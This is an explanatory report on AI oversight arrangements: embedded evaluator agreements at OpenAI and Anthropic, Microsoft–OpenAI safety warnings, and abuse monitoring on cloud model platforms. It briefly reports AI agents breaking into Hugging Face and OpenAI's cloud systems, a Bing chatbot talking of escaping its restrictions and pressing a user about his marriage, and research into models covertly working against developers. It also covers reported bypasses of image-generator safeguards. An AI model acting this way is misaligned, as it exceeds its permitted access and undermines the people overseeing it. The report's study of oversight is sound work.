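METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face intrusion, published in August, began as a two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report that raised questions about how it had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted gaps in the data, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI could have stopped after either report, and the extra visits count in its favour.

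OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the earlier problems in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. They could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why a sighting in late May never reached the people who restarted the tests in July, which was the main question for anyone who wants to know how warnings are passed on inside a company.

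METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for its experiments.

The two sides agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the public report. METR had accepted a similar rule in the spring, when each of the four companies in its risk report approved what METR could disclose about it.

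OpenAI seems to have used this power lightly in August. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone, which a statement about redactions does not cover.

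### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work on that basis. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

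As written, the terms are generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, describes METR's access to internal tools as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may comment publicly on a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

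Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The rules were looser for the company this time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, as OpenAI could in August, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who knew only the October announcement would have expected to see far more of the evidence, but perhaps the two sides had agreed the terms of this assessment separately.

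METR did publish one awkward comparison between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Companies seldom volunteer such comparisons, so it is useful to have an outsider read both versions.

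When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company could not supply the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and disclosing it could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

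### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. What the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was narrower. It has agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
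- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

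Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that the pledge is unmet, at least in its own pilot, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access.

Transluce also lists its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any access beyond the initial agreement. It sees the report before publication and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

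Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, a stricter limit than any in the August review. Wijk and colleagues wrote at length about the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and under Transluce's terms they could have published almost none of that.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a decent case for this rule, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But it means that an employee who warns an evaluator can't count on the public hearing the warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement,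 Apollo may say that it refused.

Employees may find it hard to pass on a warning. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the agents' posts on the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

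OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. It included this in the principles it set out for assessors in September, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), and the November protocols provide for disclosure periods. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure when the problem is a flaw in a safeguard.

| Term | OpenAI review, August | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI pilots, November |
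|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates. The agreed scope left out events in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Each evaluator has an agreed subject. METR sets priorities within one training run. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access |
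| Who may redact or delay | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication. In METR's November report it could redact anything non-public | OpenAI may request redactions and time to fix problems. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Warning a government or an affected party before publication | OpenAI's redaction right applied to the public report, which leaves the question open | The terms on publication leave the question open | Transluce's published terms include no such right |
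| What happens in a disagreement | The two sides looked for wording that both accepted. The report could say if important redactions remained undescribed | METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee. Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

### A dangerous finding a week before release

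Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today an evaluator working in its offices finds that the model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, and tells the developer's safety team. The team believes the product's safeguards will block such requests and keeps the release date. The evaluator thinks the safeguards are too weak.

Under the terms of the August review, the evaluator could do little within the week. Biological weapons would be outside the agreed questions, and the developer could redact the finding as non-public information. The evaluator could report that something important was missing, though probably not what it was. The report would also come too late, since even with OpenAI's cooperation the August report appeared 26 days after the first visit ended.

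METR's October terms with Anthropic are better suited to the case. A plain statement that the model gives serious help with biological weapons contains no customer data, legal advice or details of the model's design, so Anthropic could not remove it unless another category covered it. Anthropic would still need part of the week to read the text and decide what to redact. If the broader right from the November report applied, Anthropic could remove the finding, and METR might be able to say only that its conclusions depended on something it could not print.

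Under OpenAI's November agreements, what an evaluator could say depends largely on which one made the discovery. None of the four is there to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, so any of them would discover this more or less by accident. Transluce could not publish yet, because the model is internal-only until Monday. The restriction presumably ends when the model goes on sale, so the earliest Transluce could warn the public is the day people can start using it. Transluce might also have to rerun its tests, because it has said it will publish only findings from assessments of released models.

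Transluce would do better to approach the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agreement lets Transluce take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. A release date may not count as one of those conditions. But the committee is due to receive Transluce's complete findings anyway, so sending it one finding early seems well within the spirit of the agreement.

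If Apollo had run the test itself, it could include the result in a report, subject to redactions, but neither of the two reports it plans is about biology. If an employee had mentioned the result informally, Apollo would have to reproduce it or ask OpenAI to confirm it.

These clauses govern what an evaluator may say, and none lets an evaluator delay the release. The state reporting laws wouldn't help either, because nobody has been hurt yet. If the developer's published safety framework ruled out releasing such a model, releasing it could breach California's law, but the penalty would be small for a company of this size.

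The evaluator might therefore want to call a government. METR would know whom to call, since it works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. But its own rules would make an informal call difficult. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. The contract might also forbid the call, and the evaluator could easily spend two of the remaining days finding out whether it does.

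There is also no obvious victim to warn. In July a warning could have gone to one company, Hugging Face, but a biological weapon could threaten anyone, and a detailed public warning might help someone make such a weapon. The right to publish, which takes up most of these agreements, is less useful in this case than a private way to reach someone who can postpone the release.

### Dependence on access

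The policy analyst Peter Wildeford and the AI researcher David Krueger have objected that dependence on access limits scrutiny. An evaluator knows as it writes that a company it upsets may not let it back in. Gyges (2026) makes much the same argument about METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself has disclosed those ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

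METR can answer part of this objection, but it has openly conceded most of it. It relies on donations, takes no payment for such assessments, and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest that it can't remove. That protects it from financial pressure but not from the loss of access. In a footnote to the August report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had been conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims.

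Their defence is that the alternative was no independent account. Without access to OpenAI's transcripts, outsiders would still misunderstand why the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report with some softened wording was clearly worth having. The defence is weaker when most of the evidence is missing, as it was in November, because readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which the critics doubt.

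Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. It calls the November redactions a trade-off that it is still assessing. OpenAI mainly replies that the programme is new. Both companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, so removing an evaluator would now be more embarrassing than it was in the summer.

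METR's November report shows that an evaluator with revocable access can still publish alarming conclusions. According to NPR, the report prompted calls for new regulation. But it is a mild test of METR's independence, because Anthropic broadly agrees with its findings and Amodei had already warned in September that AI was speeding up AI research. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR wanted to publish a serious finding that Anthropic disputed.

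Apollo's experience supports the critics more directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in late September, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It called for access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an agreement with "scoped rules of access". Apollo did get to see training and internal use, which was central to its argument, and it secured the right to explain its limits publicly. It had little leverage beyond refusing to take part.

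Researchers who study external access generally want more of it, because an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can miss a danger. Deeper access also exposes more of a company's secrets, so proposals usually pair it with stricter security. Cotra (2026), writing in her own name and not METR's, puts more weight on what evaluators publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she wants them to release as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists can form their own view and can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. This is probably the best available answer to evaluators' dependence on the companies, but redactions limit how much it can help. Transluce plans to record its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least let readers compare the limits on different evaluators.

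These proposals would improve the eventual report, but they would help less when an evaluator has a week to act on a dangerous model and the developer disputes the finding. For that case, the contract could name a government body that the evaluator may inform immediately and in confidence, even if the developer disagrees. Such a clause need not expose trade secrets to competitors, the risk Anthropic cited for the November redactions.

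## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: warnings between a developer and a deployer

Some warnings between Microsoft and OpenAI failed to get through, in both directions, even though the companies were unusually close in 2023. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, built OpenAI's models into its search engine and image tools, and by the end of the year had an observer on OpenAI's board. Deployers also seem well placed to exchange warnings with developers. A deployer sees the model at work in its own product every day and already has a contract with the company that can change it, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's permission to look inside the company.

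### Shane Jones and the image generator

DALL·E 3 is an OpenAI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, and Microsoft used it in a product called Copilot Designer. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who had not helped develop the product, tested it in his spare time. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers that he believed he had found a way round some of the model's safeguards against violent and sexual pictures. They asked him to also file a report in Microsoft's security incident system.

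GeekWire published the reply, which he had received the same day he sent his report. The security team wrote that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that his report didn't seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. It then closed the case. The team followed its own criteria, since nobody had broken into anything, but Microsoft had sent a report about a model in its own product to a team that dealt only with intrusions.

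Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's own products and for the companies that paid to use it. He told his managers about the post. According to Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, his manager soon called to say that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted immediately and would explain why by email. He deleted it but never received the explanation or found out whether Microsoft had passed the letter to OpenAI's board.

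In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said it was unclear where the images came from but strengthened its safeguards. On 30 January Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft is based. He told them this was the kind of abuse he had worried about.

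Both companies then responded publicly. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended that he use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Microsoft later expanded the statement to say that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's channels because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had also passed the report on. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Jones said that OpenAI had never replied to him and that Microsoft had still not discussed his concerns with him.

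Microsoft's two explanations are hard to reconcile, because Jones had used the internal channel, and the people running it had closed his case and referred him to OpenAI.

He continued to raise his concerns inside the company. On 14 February he published a post asking Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer, which received more than 70,000 views, and that month he met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. By then he had more than 200 troubling images and had broadened his complaint, writing that Copilot Designer sometimes added harmful content that nobody had requested. For example, the words "car accident" alone had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. When Microsoft would not withdraw the product, he had asked it to warn users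 and give the app an adult rating in the Android app store, but it did neither.

The FTC confirmed that it had the letter and declined to say more, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and again referred to its "robust internal reporting channels".

By 8 March, 98 days after his first report and two days after these letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. Copilot refused to draw teenagers with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which relies on CNBC's reporting, says Copilot still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

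### How much of Jones's account holds up

Jones says the December technique worked, but two companies still dispute this, and he has only circumstantial support. The Decoder reports that the artist Josh McDuffie got past Copilot Designer's safeguards in late December and said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. This shows that the filters could fail, but not that they failed in the way Jones described.

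Jones's March complaints are better supported because other people reproduced some of the results. CNBC also generated troubling images. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* found weaker safeguards than in some competing products and obtained an image of a pistol branded with Elsa, the Disney princess. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures, particularly of women, from innocent prompts. Microsoft could therefore be right about the December technique and still have been selling a product with many of the faults that Jones described in March.

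Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in OpenAI's model, but that people who made pictures through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because OpenAI had put different safeguards on ChatGPT. This weakens Microsoft's reason for sending Jones to OpenAI. If OpenAI could prevent many of these pictures without changing the model, Microsoft probably could too. It also means that Microsoft's customers could learn very little from OpenAI's assurance about its own safety systems.

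Even within Microsoft, Jones had trouble getting his warning to the right people. He found that the address for reporting concerns to its Office of Responsible AI reached five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people in charge of it. Microsoft had a mature system for security threats, and Jones wanted the same for harmful model behaviour.

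### OpenAI's reported warning about Bing

A year earlier, the warning had reportedly gone the other way. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. Five weeks later, it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Fortune, 2023). The chatbot argued with people and talked of escaping its restrictions. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

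In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing and had warned it about the dangers of using the model without more training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* retell the Journal's article and add no evidence. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a summary on the site of HKCERT, a Hong Kong computer security centre. Their accounts are decent evidence of friction between the companies, but weaker evidence of exactly who warned whom, or how firmly.

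Microsoft (2023) gave a more reassuring account of the launch in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. It described testing the model extensively with OpenAI, then running several rounds of tests on Bing itself before the preview. Both accounts could be true, since two companies can test a product together and disagree about whether it is ready.

The reported advice also shows that a deployer depends on the developer for further training. Microsoft could release Bing gradually, filter its answers and limit the length of conversations, because long ones tended to go wrong. But OpenAI had to do any further training of GPT-4, and Microsoft would have had to wait for it.

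### GPT-4 in India

The companies had a joint body for such disagreements, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's summit paper says the board, whose processes dated from 2021, reviewed the most capable models before their first release or their use in products. In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, allegedly without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation public in June 2024 in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. In his second-hand account, Microsoft lacked approval, and the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely but did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved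 it.

Microsoft later withdrew the denial. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted the reversal in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that cites the Times article. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian summary of a New Yorker investigation, dates Microsoft's confirmation to April 2026, but the letter is older, so Microsoft had probably withdrawn the denial well before the New Yorker published.

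The use of GPT-4 in the test is therefore no longer in serious doubt. The evidence that the test lacked approval comes mostly from people on OpenAI's side, though there are now several of them. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's nonprofit board, heard about it informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that Altman did not tell the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him briefly in 2023. It is not entirely clear what rules bound Microsoft in 2022, because Shaw referred to a "predecessor" while Microsoft's own paper traces the safety board's processes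 back to 2021.

Users in India had also noticed problems. One described the chatbot's threats on Microsoft's public support forum on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, according to another article in Fortune (2023). A Microsoft executive nevertheless tweeted in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without complaints. He later accepted that his team had missed some cases, Semafor reported. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India on earlier models since late 2020, so the complaint may not have been about GPT-4, but it was still a warning about the product Microsoft was preparing to launch.

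It seems sensible to make a joint board responsible for warnings of this kind, because it includes both the company that sees how the product behaves and the company that can retrain the model. But the board could review only what the companies brought to it. If Kokotajlo is right, it also let the launch go ahead after it found out.

### What a deployer can repair

A deployer can put quite a lot right without help. The table uses the Microsoft cases as examples.

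| Remedy | Who can apply it | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and outputs | Deployer or developer, each in its own products | Copilot blocks "pro choice" as a prompt | Stops harmless requests, while differently worded ones may get through |
| Give the model standing instructions or shorten conversations | Deployer or developer, each in its own products | Bing limits the exchanges in a session | Leaves the underlying tendency in the model |
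| Warn users, raise the age rating or withdraw the product | Deployer | Jones requests all three for Copilot Designer | Protects only that product's users |
| Change the training data or retrain the model | Developer | Jones asks OpenAI to review DALL·E 3 from its training data onwards | Takes time, and the deployer has to wait |

Filters are quick to add, but they can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. After Microsoft's changes, Copilot refused Windows Central's harmless request for a picture of "a pro choice person". Windows Central also found that people could still trick the tool into making violent and vulgar images. Jones had argued in his LinkedIn letter that filters added to a finished model were not enough. He was right about the model's tendency to sexualise women, which no list of blocked words could remove, though filtering the finished pictures could have kept many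 sexualised images from users.

When a fault originates in the model but can be partly fixed in the product, each company has a plausible reason to leave it to the other. Microsoft could call DALL·E 3 an OpenAI product, and OpenAI could point out that its own safeguards worked, but neither argument would change the picture a customer got by typing "car accident" into Copilot Designer.

### Whether either company must tell the other today

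None of the US state laws described earlier requires a business customer to tell a developer about a model's dangerous behaviour, or a developer to pass one customer's warning to its other customers. Except under the EU's coming rules for high-risk systems, either duty has to come from the contract between them. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on those models, but a description of a model's limitations is a poor substitute for a timely warning that something has gone wrong.

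The gap matters most when the developer cannot see what its model is doing. Under zero data retention, for example, Anthropic may depend entirely on a hospital to report a problem, and other hospitals then depend on Anthropic to warn them.

Deployers' own policies partly fill this gap. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft commits to further review of models with high or critical risk in areas such as cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. This is stronger than anything Jones could invoke in 2023, but it covers only Microsoft's own conduct and gives other deployers no right to learn what Microsoft found. Those areas also do not obviously include sexualised pictures of women.

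Microsoft did hold back another company's model in 2025. It was preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 to its business customers when the Grok chatbot praised Hitler on the social network X. Microsoft spent July testing Grok 4, and one unnamed source called some of the early results "very ugly", according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Microsoft then chose a limited preview over a full launch, as Harikrishnan also reported in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (2025). The evidence is thin, but if the reports are right, Microsoft took the precaution that OpenAI had reportedly urged on it over Bing. Microsoft's caution protected its own customers, but people who used Grok 4 directly from xAI didn't know about the tests and got no benefit from them.

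A clause requiring the customer to forward warnings might have made less difference in the Jones case than expected, because Microsoft says a senior leader did forward his report. But Jones received no answer, and OpenAI's other customers received no notice that a fault might affect them too. A more useful contract would name a contact at each company, set a deadline for telling the person who reported the problem about the investigation's findings, and require the developer to alert other customers when the cause lay in the model. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, would still have to decide where the cause lay.

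When one company is both developer and deployer, it has no excuse for referring a complaint to another company. Google developed and ran the Gemini image generator, which drew people of colour in Nazi uniforms in early 2024, and it quickly suspended Gemini's images of people. xAI likewise makes Grok and owns X, where Grok was producing sexual images of real people without their consent in January 2026. xAI could act without waiting for an outside developer, yet the Michigan Attorney General (2026) announced that a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general had written to demand that it do more.

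## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google see when they host other companies' models

Microsoft also rents OpenAI's models to other businesses through Foundry, a marketplace that offers many developers' models on one bill. Amazon has a similar marketplace called Bedrock, and Google has the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. When someone abuses a model through one of these services, the host is often the first company able to notice. The developer, which could change the model, may never hear about the abuse.

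How much each company sees depends on the model as well as the marketplace, and the rules changed several times during 2026.

### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock attracted cautious customers partly because AWS kept their prompts away from the models' developers. That changed briefly when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires anyone offering its most capable models to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, each task in a spying campaign may look harmless on its own.

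When Fable 5 launched, AWS told customers they could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, and that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. AWS added a matching clause to its terms the same day, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such changes. The arrangement ended three days later, on 12 June, when Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users because of a US export control directive, as reported in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

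Fable later returned to Bedrock on different terms. ConductAtlas found that AWS deleted the sharing clause on 1 September, and by late October AWS's *Data retention* described sharing with developers as "not supported today". AWS now keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. AWS staff may read what the checks flag.

The rules for other models are looser. AWS keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models, again for up to 30 days. It stores nothing from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, so it has no history to search if someone later discovers a pattern of abuse.

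Anthropic receives no customer content from Bedrock, but it made human review by AWS a condition of access to Fable, and it decides which customers may use Claude with no data storage. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it keep and review data from its most capable models on cloud platforms, so a customer who read only that contract would think Anthropic sees more than it does.

### Microsoft Foundry

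Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a February 2025 answer on the company's support forum, that Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI cannot see them. This answer is older than the Amazon and Google rules described here.

When Microsoft's software flags a prompt, another AI model usually reviews it first. If that automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low, Microsoft may ask an authorised employee to review the prompt. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", and if Microsoft approves, it stores none of their prompts. Microsoft typically lets a customer explain or fix a problem before suspending access, except in severe or repeated cases.

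Claude is the exception on Foundry because Anthropic runs it there itself. A hospital that used Claude through Foundry would therefore normally send its prompts to Anthropic, while OpenAI would not receive the prompts of a hospital that used one of its models there.

### Google

Google puts some models from other developers in a stricter category called "Advanced AI". As of 23 November 2026, the category included every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, as well as OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models and keeps them for up to 30 days, down from 60 in May. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, it stores them outside the customer's account, and its staff may read them when necessary. For other developers' models outside the category, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default.

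What Google gives the developers is less clear. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running the tools that search these logs for abuse. By 23 November it had changed this to "Google and Model Providers", which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI now help detect abuse in some way. Google also tells customers that they must agree to share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's systems, but neither company has said whether it does.

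Google monitors large customers less closely when they use its own models. For most of those models, it logs only prompts that its software flags as suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging. The same customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out of logging for OpenAI's flagship models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. The difference may reflect the developers' demands more than favouritism by Google, since Anthropic requires data storage on every platform.

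The table covers other companies' models only. The dates show how recent each set of rules is.

| | Amazon Bedrock (October to November 2026) | Microsoft Foundry (OpenAI models: mostly 2025; Claude: 2026) | Google (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host or developer stores | Fable 5 and 5.1: everything, up to 30 days. OpenAI's closed models: flagged traffic, up to 30 days. Opus 4.8: nothing | OpenAI models: prompts and outputs, up to 30 days. Claude Fable: everything, 30 days, held by Anthropic | Advanced AI models: everything, up to 30 days. Most others: nothing by default |
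| Automated detection | AWS checks stored traffic after the model has answered | Microsoft's classifiers, then an AI reviewer. For Claude, Anthropic's own systems | Google's tools and, since autumn, the developers' |
| When a person may look | AWS staff, at flagged Fable traffic | Microsoft staff, if automated review falls short. For Claude, Anthropic's approved reviewers | Google staff, at flagged prompts |
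| Who can avoid storage | Customers approved for the model. Anthropic decides for Claude | Customers approved for modified monitoring. For Fable, customers Anthropic has approved | Projects that the developer approves, where it offers this |
| What the developer gets | No customer content | OpenAI: no access to prompts. Anthropic: the traffic itself, unless the customer has zero retention | Some role in analysing logs; its access to the text is unclear |
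| Who can suspend the customer | AWS; Anthropic, under its own contract | Microsoft; presumably Anthropic too for Claude | Google |

### From a prompt to a suspension

Suppose a thief steals a small design firm's Bedrock credentials and uses Claude Fable 5.1 to write fake invoices. The requests go to a copy of the model on AWS's computers. If the firm has forbidden AWS to store its exchanges with the model, Bedrock refuses the requests. Otherwise AWS stores each exchange and checks it afterwards, so the first invoices may reach their targets before AWS flags them.

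If the checks flag the account, an AWS employee may read the exchanges. AWS can then email the address on the account to ask what the firm is doing, and it can suspend access if the firm has broken the rules or does not reply. The general terms that AWS (2026) published in May usually give customers two business days to remove prohibited content, but AWS can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services.

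In this case the email reaches the victim, who can cancel the stolen credentials. If the customer were the fraudster, they would learn from the same email that AWS had noticed.

This process doesn't require AWS to tell Anthropic. If the thief had used an Anthropic account, Anthropic's systems could have flagged the activity. Anthropic could then have looked for the same pattern in other accounts and tightened Fable's safeguards for everyone. AWS can search its own customers' traffic, but it can't see Anthropic's customers or retrain Fable. After AWS suspends a fraudster, they could also try to buy access to the same model from Google, which wouldn't know about the suspension unless someone told it.

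The August 2025 contract in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lets Anthropic suspend a Bedrock customer who breaks its rules and ask customers to verify their identity and how they use the model. But Anthropic has little reason to investigate an account whose traffic it can't see. The contract also requires customers to tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account, but the design firm would first have to discover the theft and remember that it has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS.

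AWS used to allow slightly more sharing. In its 2024 documentation, AWS reserved the right to give developers anonymised figures from its abuse detection. Its November 2026 page does not mention this right. Anthropic could learn from such figures that fraud was rising on Bedrock, but probably not how fraudsters were getting past the model's safeguards.

### Why customers object to sharing

InfoQ quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who called Bedrock "the neutral place between companies and model providers" and argued that sharing prompts with Anthropic removed much of its value. He also objected that AWS had given security teams no advance notice.

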